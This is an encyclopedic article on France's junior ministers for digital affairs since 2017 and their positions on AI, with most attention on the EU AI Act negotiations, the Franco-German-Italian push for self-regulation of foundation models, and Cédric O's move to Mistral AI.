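# French ministers for digital affairs and AI since 2017 and their positions on AI

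## The office, the 2018 national strategy and the first AI Act draft, 2017–2022

France has had a junior minister for digital affairs for nearly all of Emmanuel Macron's presidency, which began in May 2017. The job covers broadband, online platforms, start-ups and cybersecurity, and its title has also included artificial intelligence since September 2024. Six politicians have held it at junior rank: Mounir Mahjoubi, Cédric O, Jean-Noël Barrot, Marina Ferrari, Clara Chappaz and Anne Le Hénanff. In Brussels they have represented France on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. At home they have promoted French AI companies. Cédric O co-founded one of these companies, Mistral AI, a year after he left the government, and his influence on the French position has been disputed ever since.

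### What the minister can decide

In a French government, ministers delegate rank below the full ministers, who run ministries, and secretaries of state rank below ministers delegate. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, explains that a French secretary of state is therefore much more junior than a British one.

Junior ministers of both ranks get their powers from a senior minister, and a decree sets out what each one handles. Under the French government's *Décret no 2024-986 du 7 novembre 2024* (2024), the minister delegate for transport acts "par délégation", by delegation from the full minister above him. The French government (2025) used looser wording for the ecological transition, where the minister delegate handles any business in that field that his senior minister entrusts to him. The digital post's powers are also delegated. When the French government (2019) reorganised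 the state's IT services, it cited a decree of 10 April 2019 on the powers "delegated" to Cédric O, who had taken office ten days before that decree.

The authority of the secretary of state for digital affairs varied with the issue. Mounir Mahjoubi described his role to the National Assembly's economic affairs committee in October 2017, in a hearing published as *Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d'État chargé du numérique* (Assemblée nationale, 2017). He was in charge of the directorate that designs the state's IT systems, and the day before the hearing he had spoken for France at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in Luxembourg. He had also gone over the contents of new decrees on the transparency of online platforms with the companies and administrations concerned, but he named the finance minister and the Prime Minister as the signatories. A month earlier, he had told the culture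 and education committee that he had a team of five, in a hearing the Assemblée nationale (2017) published under the same title. Five was the customary limit for secretaries of state. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, gave the same figure under an earlier government and added that secretaries of state have no administration directly at their service, so Mahjoubi was better equipped than most because he had the IT directorate.

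The French government (2022) admitted most of its ministers delegate, including Barrot, to cabinet only for business within their remit, and the French government (2024) applied the same condition to secretaries of state. Philippe Latombe, a centrist member of parliament who specialises in digital matters, complained in a written question of October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, that digital affairs now ranked last in the government's order of protocol. He noted that many experts wanted a full ministry. The reply, which came five months later, made the minister responsible for steering AI policy, in line with the national strategy and the AI Act, and for overseeing EU rules on platforms and cybersecurity, both in coordination with other ministries that have their own experts.

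The digital affairs post ranks below a full minister (usually the economy minister, who also controls much of the industrial funding), the Prime Minister and the president. Macron has made the largest AI announcements himself, beginning with the 2018 national strategy.

The voting rules of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate and vote on laws, further limit a French digital minister's influence on EU law. The Council adopts laws such as the AI Act by qualified majority: at least 55 per cent of the states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France has about 15 per cent of that population. To block a text, it needs at least three other states, and together the blocking states must represent more than 35 per cent of the population. The European Parliament must also agree to the same text. Within France, the digital minister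 does not set the national position alone. The General Secretariat for European Affairs, an office under the Prime Minister, reconciles the ministries' views and instructs the French diplomats who do most of the negotiating.

### The holders since 2017

| Holder | Dates | Rank | Parent ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounir Mahjoubi | 17 May 2017 – 27 March 2019 | Secretary of state | Prime Minister; from October 2018 economy and public accounts |
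| Cédric O | 31 March 2019 – 20 May 2022 | Secretary of state | Economy and public accounts; from July 2020 economy and territorial cohesion |
| Jean-Noël Barrot | 4 July 2022 – 11 January 2024 | Minister delegate | Economy |
| Marina Ferrari | 8 February – 21 September 2024 | Secretary of state | Economy |
| Clara Chappaz | 21 September – 23 December 2024 | Secretary of state | Higher education and research |
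| Clara Chappaz | 23 December 2024 – 5 October 2025 | Minister delegate | Economy |
| Naïma Moutchou | 5 – 12 October 2025 | Full minister | Own ministry, with the civil service |
| Anne Le Hénanff | Since 12 October 2025 | Minister delegate | Economy |

Naïma Moutchou held the portfolio for one week. The Élysée's *Communiqué de la Présidence de la République* (2025), issued on 5 October, lists her as minister for the civil service, artificial intelligence and digital affairs, the only full minister in the series. Sébastien Lecornu's government resigned the next day (Faxinfo, *Lecornu government*), which limited her to current business until a successor arrived, as is the rule for outgoing ministers in France. On 12 October she moved to the overseas ministry, and the government returned AI and digital affairs to junior rank under the economy minister, with Le Hénanff in the post (French government,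 2025). Le Hénanff still held it on 4 November 2026, when the Senate questioned her on the government's AI strategy (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*).

The digital minister's rank and parent ministry have changed with each reshuffle. O answered to two ministers at once, according to the title page of the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Cédric O* (2019). Chappaz began under the higher education minister, and three months later the French government (2024) promoted her and moved her to the economy ministry. The post has been vacant twice. When Élisabeth Borne formed her first cabinet in May 2022, the French government listed only one minister delegate under the economy minister, for public accounts, and the digital post stayed empty until Barrot's appointment in July. It was vacant again, for a shorter time, after Barrot left in January 2024.

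### The Villani report and AI for Humanity

Macron's government inherited an AI plan called France IA, which officials under his predecessor, François Hollande, had presented on 21 March 2017. Seventeen working groups had produced about sixty proposals, but the government that commissioned them left office two months after the presentation. The Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022) puts the plan first in its list of French AI policies.

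In September 2017 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, ordered a new AI strategy. Accounts differ slightly on whom he asked. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported at the time that he had entrusted the work to Mahjoubi and Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had just entered parliament for Macron's party. In the foreword to the finished report, Villani says the Prime Minister gave the task to him, and credits Mahjoubi with "full support" in laying out the initial guidelines. Roland Lescure, chairman of the economic affairs committee, also spoke in October 2017 of a mission for one member of parliament. Villani's account of who did the work is more plausible, since he was to conduct about two hundred interviews and the report carries his name.

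Villani delivered his report in March 2018. In its summary, the Mission Villani warned against spreading public money thinly across the economy and proposed concentrating it on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Villani argued that the public interest in each was large and that companies would make little progress without a push from the state. He also wanted public bodies and companies to share more of their data, since France had good researchers but no counterpart to the American platforms that collect data on a vast scale. Other chapters covered research careers, the effect of automation on jobs, the energy use of computing, and ethics. The ethics chapter focused on decisions that nobody can explain or contest, discrimination by algorithms, and autonomous weapons.

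The government built a day around the publication. On 29 March 2018 Villani and Mahjoubi opened a conference at the Collège de France in Paris, which the Collège de France's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) records, and Macron closed it by announcing the national strategy under the English name AI for Humanity. He promised about €1.5 billion of public money by the end of his term in 2022. The main measures were:

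- a national research programme under Inria, the state institute for computer science, with a small network of AI institutes (the government later chose Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse);
- new research chairs and more places for AI students, with freer rules for academics who want to divide their time between a university and a company;
- wider access to public data, above all health records, for which the state then created a central platform;
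- support for industrial projects and experiments, including driverless vehicles.

Research came first in the plan. When MESRI, the ministry of higher education and research, published its own part later that year, it called research the spearhead of AI development and said the president aimed to make France a world leader in AI.

Villani provided the analysis, and Macron decided on the strategy and its funding. Mahjoubi helped set the terms of the inquiry, backed it politically and appeared at the launch. He had no authority over several of the measures, because the research minister was responsible for research chairs and the health minister for health data.

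### Mahjoubi on the dangers

Philippe and Macron both spoke about AI's risks in these months. When Philippe launched the mission, he talked of jobs that would disappear and systems that hackers might penetrate, and asked when an artificial intelligence becomes "autonomous, alive". Macron went further in an interview with the American magazine Wired, summarised in Axios's *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018). He described a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China, and thought AI could endanger democracy. He expected citizens to demand to know what lay behind any algorithm that affected their lives.

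No comparable statement by Mahjoubi has surfaced, which is weak evidence that he never made one. In October 2017 he presented four themes to the economic affairs committee: the digital economy, the state's own IT, people excluded from online services, and security with sovereignty. AI was not among them, though Lescure brought it up in his welcome. Mahjoubi was concerned with the dangers of networks and platforms. He told the committee that cyberattacks had become massive and indiscriminate, so an attack on small firms could now threaten the country as much as one on a power station. He also said that thirteen million people in France could not use digital services, and that some of them would always need a human being at a counter.

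Two of Mahjoubi's answers come close to later arguments about AI. Asked about online hatred, he said that recognising it takes an intelligent and culturally sensitive human being, because there are many subtle ways to insult a religion or a minority. He added that platforms avoid such judgements and prefer to leave messages up. He also defended a deadline of 1 January 2018 for platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank what users see, though he expected some to miss it and promised patience with companies that showed good will. In May 2018 he proposed a wide consultation on new digital regulation, and CNNum, the government's advisory council on digital affairs, agreed to help organise it. None of this concerned systems more capable than people or beyond their control. Mahjoubi resigned in March 2019, hoping to become mayor of Paris.

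### The AI Act as adopted

Most of what his successors said about AI regulation concerned the AI Act. In its final form, the Act sorts AI systems by how people use them. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and the mass collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It treats systems as high-risk in fields it lists as sensitive, such as education, hiring, credit and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, document the system, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements. For chatbots and artificial images, the duty is mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at its product. Systems outside these categories, such as spam filters and video games, carry almost no new obligations.

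General-purpose AI models are hard to classify by use under such a scheme, because the same model can draft a contract, mark an essay or write software. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

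The Act presumes that risk when the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a processor performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from some 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25, well over the line. Providers of such models must test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless in spite of the figure, and the Commission can designate a model below the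 threshold or move the threshold itself.

Counting operations is attractive because a developer knows the number before anyone has tested the model. But better methods get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold catches the wrong models as time passes. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised the final deal for a different reason. It objected that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold at the time and that everyone else had got away with transparency rules. Llama 3.1 also passed the threshold within months.

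### Cédric O and the first draft

Cédric O took over on 31 March 2019. France held the G7 presidency that year, and on 15 May O chaired a meeting of its digital ministers in Paris on trust in digital technology. Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand attended as guests (Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances, *Réunion informelle des ministres du Numérique du G7*, 2019). In 2020 France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts. O's domestic policy was largely industrial. Le Hénanff, reviewing her predecessors' work before a parliamentary inquiry, credited O and the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, with the 2021 national cloud strategy (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). In November 2021 the government opened a second phase of the AI strategy, with about €2.2 billion of public and private money over five years and a heavy emphasis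 on training.

France was somewhat cautious about the coming EU law. In October 2020, it and thirteen other member states asked the Commission in a joint paper to keep the high-risk category narrow and to use voluntary schemes. The April 2021 draft went further in its obligations than the fourteen had proposed, but it followed the approach they favoured, basing the rules on the risk of each use. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. O's reaction to the draft has not yet been traced. His critics later judged him by a remark he made in 2022.

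Corporate Europe Observatory reports that O called for a separate European framework for AI at a technology conference in New York in 2022, even if that meant different rules on each side of the Atlantic. It quotes him as saying, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." The group uses the quote to embarrass him, because in 2023, as an adviser to Mistral, he campaigned against strict duties on AI models. Its account is second-hand and does not name the conference. If O was still secretary of state, as the group says, he spoke before 20 May 2022.

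O may have meant AI, online platforms or technology in general. The campaign group identifies the subject as AI, but the quoted sentences do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The timing also leaves room for doubt, because France held the rotating presidency of the Council from January to June 2022 and was then brokering the final compromises on the EU's two large laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. O does not name a danger either, so the remark cannot count as a view on the risks of advanced AI. It does show that a French minister, speaking publicly to an American audience, did not treat regulation as a handicap to be minimised.

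In the first half of 2022 France held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which chairs the Council's working groups and drafts compromise texts. The draft AI Act had a gap on general-purpose AI. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency had proposed to leave such systems outside the Act unless somebody put them to a regulated use. Under that proposal, a company that built a recruitment tool on a large model would have had to comply, but the model's developer would not. The French text of May 2022 reversed this approach. A general-purpose system that could serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would itself have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. The developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

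The practical argument for this was that only the developer of a large model can inspect its training data or repair its faults, not a small company that buys access to it. Developers objected that they could not manage the risks of uses they did not know about. The exclusion clause was a concession to that objection, but it also left a large loophole, because developers could easily add a line to the instructions and it is hard to check whether they did so in good faith.

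A presidency is supposed to look for a majority, and officials who have counted the votes write its drafts, so the text can't be read as O's personal position, or even as a pure statement of French interests. Still, France could have kept the Slovenian version unchanged. ChatGPT was six months from release, Mistral did not yet exist, and no French company stood to lose much from duties on large models. O left office about a week after the text began to circulate, and France completed the last six weeks of its presidency without a junior minister for digital affairs.

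## Barrot, Ferrari and the final AI Act negotiations, 2022–2024

Jean-Noël Barrot, an economist from the centrist party MoDem, became digital minister on 4 July 2022, four days after France's presidency of the Council of the EU ended. The Czech presidency continued work on the draft AI Act, and in December 2022 France voted for the Council's negotiating position. Le Grip (2023) told the National Assembly's European affairs committee in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle* that the vote was unanimous.

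The Council agreed its position on the AI Act days after ChatGPT came out. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council wanted some of the duties for high-risk systems to also cover general-purpose AI, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. So France had accepted duties on general-purpose AI in principle before they were defined.

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to regulate all foundation models, whatever their expected impact, as TIME reports in *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Developers would have to reduce risks, document their models well enough for other companies to build on them safely, and have independent experts test them before release and regularly afterwards. Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), summarised these duties in a Le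 Monde opinion piece, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began the trilogue, the closed talks in which they agree on a final text.

### Barrot on European models and on risk

Before the vote, Barrot told Politico that the Parliament's text was "excessive" and could prevent European companies from developing systems like ChatGPT, according to the trade site AI Business. He also complained that the law did not deal with intellectual property, disinformation or privacy. He thus wanted fewer duties on model developers but more protection in these other areas. Neither Macron nor the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, put forward this combination in their better-known remarks that autumn.

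The interview shows that France had changed its position by June 2023 at the latest, when Mistral was about two months old. That was months before France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023, which is commonly described, for example by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), as a U-turn under pressure from their own AI companies. Such pressure may still have hardened France's position.

In the National Assembly, Barrot spoke about AI mainly as a matter of national capacity. In April 2023 the Socialist Hervé Saulignac asked him a question written by ChatGPT, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. Saulignac then pointed out that the question left out security, freedom, democracy and the threats to civilisation. Barrot replied that Europe would soon be the first democracy with a framework for AI, which would ban some uses, allow others subject to transparency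 and audits, and simply allow the rest.

Two months later Jean-François Portarrieu, a member of a party allied to Macron's, warned of considerable risks "if we lose control" and asked about autonomous weapons. In his answer, also published in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, Barrot spoke of an "ardent obligation" to develop generative models in France and Europe. He said the technology must not end up with powerful private interests on which Europe would depend, and he wanted tools shaped by the French language and culture. On regulation, he promised a fair balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. He did not address loss of control or autonomous weapons.

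He was blunter at the summer conference of MEDEF, the main employers' federation, where he appeared beside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. He argued that technological dominance comes before dominance over norms, so "our priority is technology" (MEDEF, *Revivez #LaREF23*, 2023). He thought France had the data, computing power and talent for generative AI "in abundance". He also called AI "dual", usable for good or harm, and said that cybercriminals were already working out how to use it.

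He named two dangers in these appearances, misuse by criminals and dependence on foreign companies. Emmanuelle Anthoine, a conservative deputy, later recalled that he had dismissed ChatGPT as an "approximate parrot". If that was his considered view, it would explain why he did not dwell on systems escaping human control.

### Bletchley and the joint paper

In October 2023 Macron said after a meeting with the German government that "we don't want regulation that would stifle innovation". Le Maire and Barrot then represented France at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. France and 27 other countries signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI. At the summit Le Maire argued that "before regulating, we must innovate", named Mistral as a promising company, and suggested that the AI Act should regulate the uses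 of AI rather than the underlying models. Barrot's position was close to Le Maire's, but no remark by him at the summit has been found.

The trilogue broke down a week later, on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. On the weekend of 18–19 November, the three governments circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial document that diplomats use to float a position. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces the text.

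The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. This would require each developer to do little more than publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and its limits. Their examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and security tests in which people attack the model to find its faults. The codes could draw on principles that the G7 was then developing. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code.

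The three governments proposed no penalties at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, a sanction system "could" follow if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and not corrected the breaches. Officials would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of any remedy. Repeated violations would therefore start work on a system of penalties without penalising the company responsible. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", the Commission's idea of light rules for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

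Their main argument was that the risks lie in how AI is used rather than in the technology itself, which was also the logic of the Commission's first draft. They also did not want to impose "untested norms" on a young technology, and they feared that administrative burdens would keep European companies from competing. A German spokesperson told TIME that "regulating the foundational models too much too early" would hold back innovation. The French spokesperson said that France had defended "proportionate and balanced regulation" since the negotiations began.

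That claim is hard to reconcile with the stricter text that the French presidency drafted in May 2022, even allowing for a presidency's role as broker. There was also some unease about self-regulation in Macron's own party. Le Grip, a member, told her committee on 15 November that self-regulation could not have given companies the legal certainty that the Act would bring. She was speaking of the Act as a whole. On foundation models, she sided with the government and asked that any rules be based on proven risks. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing La France insoumise, objected in the same debate that protecting rights should come before weak regulation.

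### The replies

Members of the European Parliament from different parties rejected the idea. Axel Voss, a German conservative who negotiated for his group, wrote that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak had told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models" and perhaps transparency for the bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go".

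In Le Monde on 27 November, Bengio and his fellow researchers made an economic argument for regulating foundation models. They argued that exempting the developers of these models would put nearly the whole burden on the companies that build products with them. Many of those companies are European manufacturers in fields such as aviation, cars and health, and they would have to answer for faults in models they had not made. The researchers also called foundation models notoriously unreliable and noted that even their designers do not understand exactly how the models work. They warned of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and thought a voluntary code would be very uncertain in practice. They expected compliance to serve as a label of trust for young European developers.

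France was thinking of the few companies that might train a European rival to GPT-4, while the researchers were thinking of the far larger number that would use another company's model. The researchers had the better case on liability, because a model card does not oblige anyone to repair a defect. Their claim that regulation would be a competitive advantage was more speculative, since nobody could yet know whether customers would pay for compliance.

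On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept two tiers but added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Two officials told TIME that talks would centre on this version. But negotiators parted on 27 November without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

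### What France won and lost

On 5 December, the day before what was meant to be the last round of negotiations, Barrot told reporters that the sides were moving closer but were still some way apart. "So I don't want us to rush", he said, according to The Fox Posts' *More talks required on AI rules French minister says* (2023). He said biometric surveillance and general-purpose AI were still unresolved, and thought there were too many open points to settle in one night.

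The talks took more than 37 hours over three days and ended in a deal late on 8 December. Negotiators settled the rules on models in the first 22 hours. The Brussels news service Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach to these rules seemed to have prevailed. The table compares France's demands, including two it pressed after the deal, with the Act as adopted.

| French demand | The Act as adopted | Result |
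|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties on models | Binding duties, with codes to help providers comply | Lost |
| No second tier for the most capable models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Lost |
| Model cards as the only mandatory element | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training material | Lost |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, available a year after the duties begin | Lost, apart from the delay |
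| Regulation of uses, not of the technology | Rules mostly by use, with a separate chapter on models | Partly won |
| Favourable terms for open models | Lighter duties for open-source models without systemic risk | Partly won |
| A higher threshold for systemic risk | Threshold unchanged, but the Commission can move it | Lost for the time being |
| Narrower disclosure of training material | Disclosure kept, on a template for the Commission to write | Left to implementation |

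The second tier did European companies little harm at first, since none of their models was thought to reach it. France seems to have objected more because of the models that Mistral and others hoped to train next.

The member states got more of what they wanted on security. The Parliament had wanted a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public places, but the Council obtained exceptions for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding victims. It also kept military uses outside the Act. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Compromise reached on EU AI Act* (2023), writes that France was particularly interested in facial recognition, with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind. However, the French law on security at the Games had ruled out facial recognition and allowed only software that detects events such as crowd surges.

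### The last holdout

Macron criticised the deal within days. He warned that the Act could put European companies at a disadvantage to their rivals, and described France as probably the leading AI country in continental Europe (Futu News, *Macron warns that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act may*). The government then spent January 2024 trying to reopen the text or gather enough votes to block it. Luca Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, reports that France also tried to delay the vote of the member states' ambassadors. The Belgian presidency refused significant changes and told governments to accept or reject the text.

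France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the Act. Germany dropped its opposition in the last week of January, after its digital minister, Volker Wissing, became isolated in his own coalition. Italy held the G7 presidency and wanted to avoid a dispute. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry opposed the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for authors and artists, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

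The post of digital minister was vacant when the ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February, so Barrot had no part in the end of this campaign in that role. France, the last holdout, agreed subject to "strict conditions", which a diplomat described to Insurance Journal (2024): the rules had to balance transparency with business secrets, and the duties for high-risk systems could not overload companies with administration. The advocacy group Open Future, in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), judged that France had backed down on its two remaining objections, which were that the copyright disclosures were too broad and the systemic-risk threshold was too low.

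"Conditions" was a generous word, because the vote did not depend on any major change to the law. A source told Agence Europe, for its report *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, that there had been few last-minute changes. What France obtained was a declaration by the Commission about how it would apply the Act. In a formal statement in May, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France listed the points that mattered to it:

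- expert groups and consultations, to avoid duplicating the rules that already govern particular industries;
- a template for the summary of training data that would protect business secrets and still help copyright holders to exercise their rights;
- flexible updating of the law, especially of the criteria for classifying general-purpose models.

In the same statement, France welcomed the Act as the first building block of AI regulation worldwide. Its demands had become requests about implementation, so the government could reopen the argument later without having voted against the law.

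### Ferrari and the AI Commission

Marina Ferrari's first parliamentary hearing as secretary of state took place on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act. Maxime Minot, a conservative, accused France of weakening the trilogue compromise and then trying to block it for Mistral's sake, and pointed out that Mistral had since signed a partnership with Microsoft. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2024), Ferrari rejected the charge. She said that France had argued in the trilogue for an "open" approach to AI, and that Mistral had announced from the start that it would combine open-source and commercial models. She would not advocate for one company, she said, but she thought people should be pleased when a French firm ranked among the world's three best. A week earlier, in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, she had called the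 Microsoft partnership good news for French and European industry.

Ferrari's remarks on AI's dangers at the hearing concentrated on disinformation. She said generative AI made false news spread virally and welcomed the Act's requirement to identify artificial content. She acknowledged that visible marks can be removed and that more robust cryptographic marks were still proprietary, and said Europe therefore needed a common standard.

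That same morning the government's AI Commission had delivered its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, to Macron. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired the commission, and Cédric O and Mensch were among its members. The commission made 25 recommendations and asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. It wanted a large investment fund, more computing power, easier access to personal data for research and a world organisation for AI. Ferrari wanted a data marketplace, preferably organised at European level, in which developers would pay rights holders fairly. She also wanted easier access to health records, with a French or European cloud to store them.

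The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, again unanimously. Ferrari said it would allow the EU to regulate AI better "while preserving innovation" (Brussels Signal, *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). The second AI safety summit opened in Seoul the same day, and France, due to host the next one, signed its declaration.

At a business conference on 5 June, Ferrari predicted that AI would have a positive effect in every sector. She accepted the need to guard against misuse, but expected trust to come also from "very concrete demonstration" of what AI could do in daily life (Artefact's *Key learnings from the introduction words of Marina Ferrari* (2024)). Her emphasis matched the government's plans for its own summit. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that France had put openness and innovation ahead of the misuse and loss of control of advanced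 systems, which were the subjects of the Bletchley summit. The government resigned that month after losing a snap election, and Ferrari stayed on as a caretaker until Clara Chappaz replaced her on 21 September.

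## Cédric O, Mistral AI and the AI Act after 2022

In March 2024, Ferrari rejected the suspicion that France had negotiated on Mistral's behalf. That suspicion was based largely on Cédric O's roles in government and at Mistral. He was digital minister until May 2022, and was a shareholder in Mistral and its public affairs adviser when France resisted the rules on foundation models in the autumn of 2023.

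### From the ministry to Mistral

O was a founding member of En Marche, Macron's political movement, and treasurer of the 2017 campaign, according to a biography by the PRAIRIE Institute, a Paris centre for AI research. He then advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy until he became a minister.

In July 2022, two months after leaving office, Cédric O set up a consulting company called Nopeunteo. He was its only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. The HATVP, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, reviews former ministers' private jobs and keeps the register of lobbyists.

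Mistral grew out of a plan for a non-profit. In the summer of 2022 Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, was seeking support for a state-backed AI research body. He then joined Arthur Mensch and two engineers from Meta, and they founded a company instead. Fortune (2025) reports that O, Samuelian-Werve and his partner at Alan became advisers and major shareholders when Mistral launched in early 2023. O held his shares through Nopeunteo. The PRAIRIE Institute describes him as a "non-executive co-founder".

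In June 2023, Cédric O helped start an open letter against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory names two other initiators, Airbus chairman René Obermann and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia. Some 150 European companies signed the letter. They claimed that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", and objected to heavy duties on foundation models regardless of their use. Bengio and his fellow researchers later argued that such duties would benefit European manufacturers, including those in aviation.

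That September the Prime Minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up the AI Commission, a committee on generative AI. O and Mensch sat on it with people from Meta, Google, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes. O therefore spent about five months advising the government on AI while advising Mistral on its dealings with governments.

He gave up his role at Mistral in February 2024 and founded another company later that year. Sifted's *Mistral cofounder and former tech minister Cédric O nearing €10m seed deal* (2024) names the company as The Marshmallow Project and O as its chief executive. In *Marshmallow Project*, daphni, one of its investors, describes the product as a voice-based AI companion for children that needs no screen. By May 2026 the company had about thirty employees and was selling directly to parents. It adapts other companies' models rather than training its own from scratch.

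### Uses or technology

O set out his case against the Act under oath on 13 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) shows that he spent most of the hour on Europe's shortage of private capital, which he considered the main obstacle to its sovereignty. He was less hostile to the AI Act than his reputation suggests, calling it broadly satisfactory and its original version very balanced. He thought it went wrong when the EU started to regulate the technology itself.

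O borrowed the French engineer Luc Julia's comparison that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. He saw no sense in basing duties on a model's training compute, because a powerful model might study clouds for the national weather service, help a laboratory develop medicines or suggest cat videos. He would accept very strict duties for products in risky fields, or for a company with so many users that it shapes the market. The EU's platform laws, which he had helped negotiate, already base stricter duties on user numbers.

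Mensch had made the same argument during the negotiations. In a November 2023 statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared language models to the programming language C. He argued that people can write malware in C and governments respond by banning malware, so "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage".

O's weather example fits the Act badly. A model that only forecasts the weather is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's chapter on those models does not cover it, no matter how much computation was used to train it. If the weather service used another company's general-purpose model, the chapter's duties would apply to that company.

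The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She later added that computing power determines what a company can do. Her second answer can be taken further. Rules on use work when an identifiable company sells a product for a stated purpose and is responsible for it. A criminal who asks a model for help is outside that arrangement, and he gets the same help whatever purpose the developer intended. A capable model may also supply knowledge that a malware author lacks, which the programming language C does not. The examples of such dangers in the Act's preamble include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

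Mistral's first model had this problem in 2023. According to Sifted, it could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which competitors' models filtered out. Mensch held that the developers who build on a model must make it safe. That is reasonable when a bank builds a chatbot, but anyone could use Mistral's model directly. The case also supports O on one point, since the model was far below the Act's compute threshold.

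### Which models cross the line

The usual estimate of training operations, 6 × parameters × training tokens, can be rearranged to show how much text a model of a given size can learn from before it reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25:

tokens at the threshold ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × parameters).

Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. Six times 7 billion is 4.2 × 10^10, so the model would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, some fifteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. For Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024 with 123 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 13.6 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Mistral did not publish its own figure, but a model of this size could plausibly have crossed the threshold.

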